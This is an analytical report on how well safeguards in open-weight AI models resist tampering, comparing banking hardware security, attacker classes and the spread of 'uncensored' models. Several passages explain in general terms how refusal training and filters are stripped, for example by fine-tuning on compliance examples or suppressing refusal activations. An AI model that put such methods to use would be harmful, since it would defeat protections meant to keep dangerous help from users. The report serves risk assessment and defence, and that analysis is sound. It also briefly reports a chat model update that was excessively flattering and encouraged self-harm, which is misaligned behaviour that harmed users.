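# Tamper resistance of safeguards in open-weight AI models: classes of attacker, targets of change, and release decisions

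## Open weights and the safeguards built into them

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in an AI model still works after someone has changed the model, on purpose or by accident, in a way that leaves it useful. A safeguard here is any measure that aims to stop a model from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Tamper resistance matters mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot repair a broken safeguard in other people's copies as it could on its own servers, so the safeguards last only as long as they withstand the changes those people make. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people can at present remove such safeguards quickly and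 cheaply.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces a probability for each token (word fragment) that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. In training, the developer feeds text through the model, measures the error in its predictions of the next token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts and skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this first phase of training, called pretraining.

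The result is a large file. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.1 terabytes. Nothing in it marks which weights encode knowledge of chemistry and which encode the safeguards. Anyone with the file, standard software and enough hardware can run the model.

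An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none came with the account of the training data that the definition requires. A weight holder (anyone with a copy of the weights and the freedom to change it) therefore usually cannot repeat the original training or inspect what went into it, but can continue training the model, which is enough for most purposes.

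Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. As in pretraining, the software computes the error L on a batch of examples, works out how L would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient, ∇L), and replaces the weights w with w − η∇L, where η is a small number that scales the change. Each update is one step. A fine-tuning run may need only a few hundred steps, a tiny fraction of what pretraining takes, and can still change a model's tone, its specialty or how readily it answers, because the weights already encode the underlying skill and the new training only has to redirect it. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some, and anyone who has the weights can use the same method.

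Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, since common training software stores several further numbers for each weight it updates. Adapters avoid most of this extra memory use because the user freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra ones beside them. In the best-known design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the extra weights form two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to an original weight matrix W. For example, if W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W. LoRA works when the desired change is simple enough to fit this restricted form, as it often is. The finished adapter is a small file that its maker can share separately or merge permanently into W. The frozen model must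 still fit in memory, so a laptop cannot train an adapter for a trillion-weight model, but a single good graphics card is enough for a model of modest size.

People modify open models on a large scale, mostly for harmless reasons such as adding a language or a company's own documents. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than three million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Casper and colleagues note that modified models also include thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

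### Hosted models and downloaded models

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests through an API. Some companies offer the same model both through an API and as downloadable weights. For example, customers can use Ergo through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, or run it themselves.

With a hosted model, every request and answer passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls. The operator can therefore vet customers, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, in April 2025 and returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. That August, OpenAI published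 the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues record at over three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

A developer does keep some legal control. Ergo's licence lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, on condition that they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. On Bedrock, Amazon can enforce that policy by cutting off a customer's access. To enforce it against someone running a private copy, Amazon would first have to learn of the violation, and it receives no usage data from downloaded models. Open models also tend to pass between many users, often in several countries, and each may alter the model before passing it on. Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder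 to establish who is accountable for a harm. For example, someone fine-tuning the model to improve its translation may have unintentionally removed a safeguard several modifications earlier.

After release, a developer can still halt further downloads, which AISI thinks can slow a model's spread, or offer a safer and better replacement to make the model obsolete sooner. Neither measure recalls the copies people already have. When someone discovers a new way around a hosted model's defences, the developer can respond the same week, but the defences in a published model stay as they were on the day of release. They have to hold against methods that people invent years later, on hardware that keeps getting cheaper.

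AISI describes a continuum from fully closed to fully open models, along which a developer can move in stages and watch how people use the model at each one. Between the two ends, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, which allows the developer to inspect the training examples. Fully open release has real benefits, including customers' control over their own systems and independent safety research on near-frontier models, which the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made possible. People disagree about whether those benefits justify a given release.

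### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

Safeguards differ in where they sit, and this decides what a person receives along with the weights.

Software filters sit around the model. A typical filter is a second, smaller model that reads the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and blocks what it classes as dangerous. For example, the French AI company Mistral runs protective barriers on its own interface. When it published the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, it warned that these barriers do not automatically come with the weights, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Anyone who hosts the model must set up their own. Some developers ship a filter with the weights, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on. AISI still considers such filters useful because they protect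 against accidental harm and unsophisticated users, and give companies that build products on the model a starting point.

Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Usually, people or another model then compare alternative answers, and further training rewards the preferred ones. Developers hope the model will learn to decline harmful requests that were not in its training data, while still helping with innocent ones that sound similar. Mistral Large 4 is one example. Mistral reports that it refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public test sets, which the company calls the highest rate among open models. Unlike barriers on the interface, refusal behaviour is part of the downloaded model. The training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, though, so a model that declines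 to explain how a toxin works may still be able to explain it.

The remaining approach is to ensure that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. With data filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns their content. Casper and colleagues cite two projects that filtered material related to biological risk out of the pretraining data and produced models that knew significantly less about the subject. Unlearning is additional training that aims to remove or suppress what a model already knows. Because filtering must happen before pretraining, a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through, and may then have to start again.

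Different safeguards handle a request for help making a pathogen more transmissible in different ways. An input filter blocks the request before the model processes it. A model with refusal training processes the request and declines. A model whose developer filtered the training data may well try to answer, but produce something vague or wrong. A developer can use all of these safeguards together, and closed developers often combine several. When the weights are made public, only the safeguards built into them are included by default.

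### How far open models trail closed ones

This matters because several capable open-weight models were released in late 2026. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face at the end of October, after three weeks of extra training that raised its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Ergo followed in December. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the best open-weight scores on eight of nine public benchmarks.

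Analysts usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by how long ago the best closed model matched the best open model's current score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 index points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated about three months. Four months is still a fair summary of the lag in general ability, since newer estimates from others fall on both sides of it. Mozilla got 4.4 months in September from data on how long a task models can complete, and Hugging Face's autumn report gave a range of two to five months. On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open models needed to reach earlier frontier scores, and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days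 behind and Ergo 177.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is probably too short for some of the abilities that safeguards exist to contain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. AISI tested that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

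How open models compare with closed ones depends heavily on the test. In Amazon's table, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public software-engineering benchmark, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On a public benchmark of scientific computing tasks, it scores 35.7 against Astra's 67.9. Amazon also tested models on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. On these, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon picked the tasks and ran the tests, so Ergo's lead over its open rivals warrants some skepticism. The closed models' lead over Ergo is easier to believe, because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate it.

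It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI's figure of four to seven months is down from the six to ten it had measured for earlier open models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* argues that the gap for Chinese models, which make up much of the open field, could grow to nine months. It cites tighter American controls on rented computing power and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. It also reports scores of 65 for the closed Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the general index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, though the firm had recently changed its method in a way that put the Chinese models somewhat further behind.

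Even nine months gives the rest of the world little time to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Extrapolating from a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models of similar skill would arrive between August and November 2026, though a sudden jump may take longer to match than steady progress. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

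## The three classes of attacker in transaction security, and how far they apply to model weights

A safeguard that stops a curious student may not stop an intelligence agency, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies the attacker. Banks faced this problem in the early 1980s, when they realised that ordinary operating systems would not protect customers' PINs, and the cryptographic keys behind them, well enough. They moved these secrets into security modules, small computers in robust metal cases. *Transaction Security System*, a 1991 paper by Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens, described IBM's design for such equipment and sorted its potential attackers into three classes.

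### IBM's classes of attacker

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), a paper on attacks against smartcards and other security chips, restates the three classes. Class I attackers are clever outsiders who may not know enough about the system, have moderately sophisticated equipment at best, and tend to look for an existing weakness rather than create one. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialist training, potential access to most of the system and often very good instruments. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, analyse the system in depth, design new attacks and use the most advanced tools. They may also recruit Class II attackers. For a bank's security module, the three might be a student who bought a discarded unit, a maintenance engineer, and a foreign intelligence service.

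The classes help a designer decide how much protection is enough. Rae and Wildman (2003) report in *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Secure Devices* that Abraham and colleagues argued a system should withstand Class I and Class II attackers but need not withstand Class III. This was a sensible limit for a bank. Anderson and Kuhn knew of only one industry, nuclear weapons, whose engineers had designed packages to survive a Class III opponent with unsupervised access. One was a seismic sensor for checking compliance with a test ban, placed in a steel tube at the bottom of a borehole and covered with concrete. Anderson and Kuhn thought that even major banks would never tolerate the expense and inconvenience of protection on that scale.

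*Physical Tamper Resistance*, Anderson's 2007 chapter for his textbook *Security Engineering*, says that IBM designed its 4753 module to stop insiders, and that the later 4758, which cost about $2,000, was designed and certified to stop funded organisations.

The 1991 paper also lists types of attack. In a microcircuit attack, someone probes the chip or makes it malfunction. In a counterfeiting attack, someone replaces the secure device with an imitation, which may first require stealing data from the real one. Eavesdropping means collecting the signals that a device radiates. The types of attack are independent of the classes of attacker, since a student and an intelligence agency could both eavesdrop on the same machine.

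The division of attacks into code, data and parameters, covered in the next section, sorts attacks on AI systems by the part of the system they change. Neither list uses this division, which is easy to confuse with IBM's classes because both have three members. IBM's "Class II" refers to a kind of attacker, not to an attack on data.

The classes only roughly predicted which attackers could break which devices. Kuhn broke the DS5002FP, a security chip from Dallas Semiconductor. A European signals agency had described the chip's series as the most secure on general sale. He used an ordinary computer, a circuit that cost less than $100 and a test clip that cost about $200. The attack took less than three months in a student laboratory and bypassed the chip's physical protection without exploiting any physical weakness in it. Anderson and Kuhn therefore counted it as a Class I attack. IBM's 4758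 had a similar problem. Anderson could not find a way to attack its hardware, but he and his students found sequences of legitimate commands that made it leak PINs or keys.

Equipment also became a poor way to tell the classes apart. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip, cost several million dollars in 1996, but attackers on a low budget could rent time on one. By 2007 Anderson considered the classification a bit dated for this reason and recommended profiling the likely attackers for each application instead. The same objection applies to AI, because someone who cannot afford the hardware to fine-tune a very large model can rent it by the hour.

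There is no documented evidence that research on AI safeguards developed from the IBM paper. The paper that introduced TAR, an early method of training tamper resistance into a language model, does not cite the IBM paper. Applying the three classes to model weights is therefore an analogy, and its usefulness depends on how closely a file of weights resembles a bank's sealed device. They differ most in what the attacker can reach, what happens when someone tampers, and how much one successful attack helps everyone else.

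### Access to the device and access to the weights

Anderson and Kuhn held that the critical question was always whether an opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. The security modules banks used at the time were vulnerable to anyone who visited regularly. A service engineer could disable the tamper sensors on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Banks did not worry much about this, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and controlled service visits closely, which provided much of the modules' security.

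Rae and Wildman built their classification around access. They distinguish four levels:

- possessing the device, which means being able to open it and break its seals with impunity
- handling it without breaking the seals
- approaching it without touching it
- communicating with it over a network, which they call interface access

They combine each level of access with the attacker's goal, such as recovering a key or getting at the data directly. An evaluator can then exclude any level of access that the planned use of the device rules out. For a cash machine, the evaluator might assume that customers can neither open nor handle the internals, while a technician can handle them but not break the seals. The holder of a smartcard has every level of access.

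Classifying attackers by level of access carries over to AI better than the three classes do. A customer of a hosted model can reach it only through its interface, while someone with the weights possesses the model itself. A developer who publishes weights cannot rule out any level of access for anyone. A teenager with the file has the same access as a government laboratory, and they differ only in skill, money and hardware.

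A bank's module is also an odd comparison for open weights, because the bank wants the module to stay secure. Open weights are more like pay-TV cards, which interested Anderson and Kuhn more. The subscriber owns the card, can buy several more, and may want to break it to watch channels for free. But attackers who take chips apart use some of them up, and Anderson and Kuhn report that reverse-engineering a chip layer by layer usually took about six samples. Someone with a model's weights can make as many copies as they have disk space for, and experiment on each without risking the original.

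Class II is hard to apply to open weights. An insider at a bank matters mainly because of access, and every weight holder already has complete access to the parameters. An AI company's insiders still know things that outsiders often don't, such as which documents the company removed from the training data and which attacks it prepared its safeguards for. A former employee could therefore save an attacker some work, but it is unclear how much, because a weight holder can also find out a lot by trial and error.

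### Erasing the secret

A sealed device can respond to an attack. In early security modules, opening the lid tripped switches that cut power to the memory, which destroyed the keys stored there. Attackers learned to cut through the casing instead. IBM then tried winding thin wire around the electronics and setting it in epoxy, so that drilling or milling would break the wire and trigger erasure. IBM's 4753 used a membrane printed with conductive ink, and its 4758 used a sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors, buried in a chemically similar material that made them hard to find. Better devices also have temperature alarms, because very cold memory chips retain their contents for seconds or minutes without power.

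All of these designs need a sensor, a source of power and a secret small enough to destroy quickly. They can also produce false alarms. Anderson describes buying security processors online that arrived dead, because a device that destroys its keys when frozen may not survive the cold of an aircraft hold.

When a bank's security module detects tampering, it permanently erases its keys, which ends the attack. A file of weights can't do this, because it has no sensor or power and does nothing until someone loads it into a program. It also contains no small secret to erase. The knowledge that makes a model dangerous in some hands is spread through the same numbers that make it useful, and the holder has all of them from the start. A developer might train a model so that fine-tuning it for harmful purposes also damages its general abilities. But an attacker who ruined a copy this way could start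 again from the original file, so the damage can prolong an attack but not end it.

Ordinary software is a closer comparison. Security researchers call a user who attacks a program on their own computer a man-at-the-end attacker, in contrast to a man-in-the-middle, who intercepts messages between two other parties. Encryption can largely protect against a man-in-the-middle, but it does not help against someone who controls both the program and the machine that runs it. *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques*, by Ahmadvand, Pretschner and Kelbert, gives cheating in games and disabling licence checks as typical examples of man-at-the-end attacks.

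Software companies have fought these attackers for decades. Most of their protections monitor the program for changes and respond to any they detect, for instance by shutting the program down or alerting the company's server. Suppose a film service lends films for a week and relies on a program on the customer's computer to enforce the limit. The customer can reset the stored expiry date, alter the part of the program that checks it, or record the film as it plays. The service can make each of these harder, but the program has to decrypt the film for the customer to watch it. Ahmadvand and colleagues conclude that such protections offer no hard guarantees and that attackers with enough time and resources eventually defeat them all. The protections can increase the time and resources an attack takes, although Ahmadvand and colleagues knew of no study that had thoroughly measured by how much.

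Model weights are harder to protect than ordinary programs in one respect. The maker of a program can hide a check among its instructions, and the user's computer will carry it out until someone finds and removes it. Weights contain no instructions, and the holder chooses the software that runs them. A developer could require the model to run only inside special hardware that keeps the weights encrypted, but then it would no longer be an open-weight model.

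Weights may be easier to protect than software in another respect. A licence check is often a small piece of logic that an attacker can find and cut out. If a safeguard consists of missing knowledge, there is nothing to cut out, and the attacker has to supply the knowledge. Software's poor record is therefore a reason to be sceptical about safeguards in weights, but it does not prove that all of them must be easy to defeat. Only testing can establish how much work each one forces on the attacker.

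### One break can supply everyone

The IBM rule that a device need not withstand Class III attackers, which are funded organisations, makes sense if breaking one device exposes few others. This is mostly true of well-designed hardware. Each DS5002FP has its own secret key, so an attacker who extracts one key has the secrets of only that device. The designers of early American nuclear weapon locks could not give every weapon its own code, but they let only a small batch of warheads share one.

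Anderson and Kuhn warned about electronic wallets, a form of digital cash, because most of the systems then in use stored the same secret in every retailer's terminal. They advised designers to make sure such a system would keep working after attackers had learned the secret. An open-weight model is in this position from the day of its release. Everyone downloads the same weights, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them.

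Suppose, hypothetically, that a bank has 500 security modules and that each is attacked once, with a 1% chance of success. On average, five are broken and the other 495 stay secure. Now suppose that 500 people each try to strip the safeguard from the same open-weight model, again with a 1% chance each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and anyone who succeeds can share the result with everyone. In practice, many people would try the same methods and fail together, so the chance of a break would be lower, but still far above 1%.

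The entertainment industry learned about this from file sharing. In November 2002, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, examined the networks through which people share films, music and passwords. Princeton CITP's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post about the paper, summarises its argument. People who want to share files will find a way. Where file sharing is widespread, copy protection has to be perfect, because a single unprotected copy is enough for anyone who wants one, a problem the post calls "break once, infringe anywhere". There is little hope of protection that strong.

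EFF, the American digital rights group, lists three assumptions behind the argument. Some users will have any widely distributed object in a form they can copy, users will copy it if doing so is possible and interesting, and fast connections link users. Open weights satisfy the first assumption more completely than films do, since every user can copy the model. The third, about fast connections, holds for most models. At 100 megabits per second, a file of 1.1 terabytes, about the size of the largest open models, takes roughly a day to download. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, takes about five minutes. If the change fits in an adapter, people who already have the original model need to download only the adapter.

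Let C be the cost of removing a safeguard for the first time, n the number of people who use the result, and d the cost of a download. The average cost per user is then C/n + d. Suppose, again with invented figures, that C is $500,000 and d is $2. For comparison, suppose that working out how to open a sealed device also costs $500,000, but opening each further device takes $400 of parts and labour.

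| Number of users | Average cost, sealed devices | Average cost, copied model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,400 | $500,002 |
| 1,000 | $900 | $502 |
| 100,000 | $405 | $7 |

For a single attacker, the hardware attack and stripping the safeguards from a model cost almost the same. With 100,000 users, the hardware attack still costs about $400 per user, because someone has to do physical work on every device, while the stripped model costs almost nothing per user.

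Even the average understates the problem, because users do not normally split the cost. Whoever makes the first stripped copy, whether for money, reputation or fun, pays C, and everyone after that pays only d. If the developer makes the safeguard ten times harder to remove, C rises to $5 million, but anyone who downloads the result still pays $2. A higher C helps because fewer people can afford to go first, and it takes longer for one of them to succeed. A senior official at a government agency told Anderson and Kuhn much the same about chips, saying that protection can at most impose cost and delay on a capable and motivated opponent.

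If a Class III attacker strips a model of its safeguards and shares it, Class I attackers can use it too. So can people whom the IBM scale leaves out, because even its Class I attackers are clever, and someone who downloads a stripped model doesn't have to be.

The copying argument has limits. It requires the first attacker to publish the modified model. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals often wants other people to use the result, but an intelligence service that had spent millions on restoring a model's knowledge of biological weapons would have good reasons to keep it secret. The model could still leak, as several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, but leaks are a much less reliable route than deliberate publication. Unlike a pirated film, a stripped model can also be worse than the original, because the attack may damage its abilities. The largest models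 also need expensive hardware that most downloaders do not have, whereas a film needs only a screen.

### Stripped models in circulation

The most recent count of published stripped models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for terms that suggest someone has deliberately removed a model's safeguards, crawled the pages of known producers, and had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on ordinary computers. These figures are approximate because no human checked the classifications and the count is of pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights.

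Two earlier studies used different definitions. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from about 1,200 known uncensored models, traced which other models people had built from them or trained on the same data, and reached a total of 11,598. They tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored. Their definition includes models that never had safeguards, so their download figures overstate the demand for stripped models. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified release from Mistral. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a journal article from October 2025, covered 8,608 models with modified safeguards. According to 10a Labs, that study found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so even models advertised as uncensored do not answer everything.

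The three totals should not be added together or read as a trend, but all are in the thousands, and they indicate that copying is organised. In the 10a Labs data, at least 1,055 accounts produced stripped models and at least 1,011 repackaged them, and only 24% of the producers did both. Three accounts, one of which takes requests from the public, made 52% of the compressed copies.

10a Labs argues that this makes takedowns ineffective, since there are on average 2.4 compressed copies for every original. One producer raises that average, because other people made about 1,800 copies of its 192 models, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9, and some originals may have no copies. One of the three large repackaging accounts, which had posted 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that these models persist elsewhere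 but does not say how many. Lin and colleagues give firmer evidence of spread, having found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other leading platforms. Removing a model from its producer's page clearly does not remove it from circulation, but a few accounts do much of the repackaging, which suggests that a website could still make stripped models harder to find.

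Making a stripped model has also become easier. Until late 2025 it required some knowledge of how language models work internally, but then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. Producers published about 89 new original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the change, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. In IBM's terms, a task that had required skilled outsiders became possible for anyone who can follow instructions, and no funded organisation was involved at any point.

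Yet use does not seem to have followed supply. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, that use or recommend a stripped model, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new projects began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the tool appeared and around the time that software for downloading and running models with one command matured. The timing alone does not show that this software caused the growth, but it fits the cost formula. Once stripped models exist, the number of people who use them depends on d, and reducing C further changes little. People can also use a stripped model without downloading anything, by chatting with a bot on Telegram, which 110 of the projects mention.

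Most of this evidence concerns refusal training, which is cheap to remove. It shows that models stripped of it spread easily after someone publishes them, but it is much weaker evidence that a funded organisation would publish a model that had cost it millions.

### Grading attackers who steal weights

The nearest modern equivalent of the IBM classes deals with the opposite problem, keeping weights from getting out. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about how AI companies could protect their weights from theft, and sorted attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. OC5 covers the most capable operations of well-resourced states, while OC3 is a broad category that includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Each grade includes all the capabilities of those below it, and RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a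 continuum rather than distinct groups.

RAND's scale avoids some of the weaknesses of IBM's. It has no separate class for insiders, whom the experts regarded as a significant source of risk across many kinds of attack. It is also tied to specific methods. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each grade of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company can therefore look up which defences it needs against the attackers it is worried about, and RAND defines a matching security level for each grade.

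According to the report, a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure can also reuse them, so one more attack costs far less than developing the capability. This resembles the copying argument, except that with stolen weights the savings stay within the organisation that made the investment unless it decides to share.

RAND excludes open-weight models from its analysis because securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Its grades describe who can get the weights, and anyone can get the weights of a published model. Someone assessing an open-weight safeguard instead needs a scale for how much computing power, data and expertise it takes to defeat the safeguard while keeping the model useful.

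Read as a guide to who could break the safeguard first, the IBM classes can give a rough first version of that scale. Class I would be a hobbyist with one graphics card and published tools. Class II would be a specialist who knows how the developer built the safeguard. Class III would be an organisation that can pay for long training runs and assemble its own data on a dangerous subject. But IBM's rule that a device may ignore Class III does not apply to published models. The rule was safe for a bank because a break by a funded organisation would usually affect only the devices it had attacked. An organisation that breaks a published model's safeguard can share the result, so ignoring Class III is safe only as long as every organisation that succeeds keeps the result to itself.

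## Code, data and parameters as targets of a change

An attacker of any class can switch off a filter or fine-tune a model. Predicting which safeguards will survive therefore requires knowing which part of the system the attacker changes, as well as the attacker's skill and funding. An AI system has three main parts that someone could change. The code is the software that loads the model and passes text in and out of it. The data is the text the developer trains the model on and the text the model reads in use. The parameters are the model's weights.

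### Where the division comes from

This division has no standard source, although parts of it appear in several taxonomies. The closest match is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. It lists six capabilities that an attacker might have against a predictive AI system, such as a spam filter. Three are control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. The others are control of the inputs at test time, the degree of control over the labels on training examples, and the ability to query the model.

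The NIST taxonomy includes code, data and parameters in a longer list that sorts attackers by what they can do. In that list, source code also covers the learning algorithm and any third-party libraries it uses, whereas the code that matters most for a released model is the software that runs it. Most of the attackers in this part of the taxonomy want to sabotage or spy on someone else's system. For generative AI, NIST adds the goal of misuse, which Vassilev defines in a slide presentation as deliberately getting around the owner's technical restrictions on a system's use. Stripping a safeguard from an open model fits that definition much better than it fits sabotage or spying.

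Tampering is also one of the six threats in STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege), a checklist that software engineers use to find weaknesses in a design. Microsoft's *Tampering* page defines it as changing data without authorization, for example by altering a database or a message in transit. This definition does not separate code, data and parameters, and a file of weights would count as data. "Without authorization" also fits open weights badly, since licences such as Ergo's explicitly allow users to modify the model. One remedy Microsoft recommends, a digital signature, would let people check that they have downloaded the file the developer published, but would not stop them from changing it afterwards.

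A third division of attacks by target appears in *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to check that a remote computer has run a language model correctly. It considers attackers who tamper with weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text) or prompts. The attacker here runs the model and gives a customer a false answer. This attacker has to avoid detection, for instance by leaving the activations in the last layer almost unchanged, whereas someone with a private copy of an open model does not.

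The division into code, data and parameters is therefore best treated as a working one, which is useful if it helps to match each kind of change with the safeguards it can defeat.

### One model with three safeguards

Suppose a company wants to stop its open-weight chat model from helping anyone make a pathogen more transmissible. It puts an output filter in the serving code, trains the model to refuse such requests, and leaves hazardous documents on the subject out of the training data.

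A user can defeat the filter by changing the code so that the chat model runs in software that never calls the filter. Even if the filter is a trained model with its own weights, the user doesn't need to attack those weights. Casper and colleagues describe external safeguards of this kind as trivial to disable. The chat model's weights stay the same, so it still declines dangerous requests and still lacks the knowledge to answer them well.

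A change to the parameters, such as fine-tuning on examples of compliance, can defeat the refusal training, and the model will then attempt to answer requests it used to refuse. If the filter is still running, it can block those answers. This protection matters most for users who mean no harm. A firm that fine-tunes the model on its own documents may weaken the refusals without noticing, and the filter then protects the firm's customers. A malicious user will have removed the filter too, but the answer may be vague or wrong because the model was never trained on the relevant documents.

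An attacker cannot defeat the third safeguard by changing the original training data, because pretraining is over and adding a document to the dataset no longer affects the weights. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge in some other way. One option is to train the model further on hazardous documents, which changes the parameters. Another is to put a document in the prompt, which changes only the input data. The second option requires far fewer resources, but the attacker must already have the right document, and the model can use it only in that conversation.

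| Change | Output filter | Refusal training | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: run the model without the filter | Gone | Intact | Intact |
| Parameters: fine-tune on examples of compliance | Intact if still running | Weakened or gone | Mostly intact |
| Parameters: fine-tune on hazardous documents | Intact if still running | May weaken | Weakened |
| Input data: put a hazardous document in the prompt | Intact if still running | Mostly intact | Bypassed for that conversation |
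| Activations: suppress refusal as the model runs | Intact if still running | Bypassed during the run | Intact |

To get a competent answer about the pathogen, an attacker has to overcome all three safeguards, though one round of fine-tuning might both remove the refusals and supply the missing knowledge. For a subject that the company did not remove from the training data, such as how to write a convincing scam email, the attacker only has to remove the filter and the refusals.

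### Cases that do not fit neatly

Fine-tuning belongs under parameters rather than data, even though collecting examples may be much of the attacker's work. The examples have no effect on a safeguard until training on them alters the weights. A workable rule is to classify a change by what is different the next time the model runs.

Classifying a change by its target can hide who did what. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" for attacks that insert or modify training examples, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. If someone slips harmful examples into a public dataset and an unsuspecting developer fine-tunes a chat model on it, the attacker has changed only the data, while the developer has changed the parameters. Similarly, when the owner of a closed model lets customers fine-tune it through an interface, the customer uploads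 examples and the owner's computers update the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to bypass GPT-3.5's safeguards.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark and toolkit for testing tamper resistance, notes that some attackers disguise their training examples to get them past the model owner's inspection. Someone who downloads the weights faces no such inspection, because they can choose the examples and run the training themselves.

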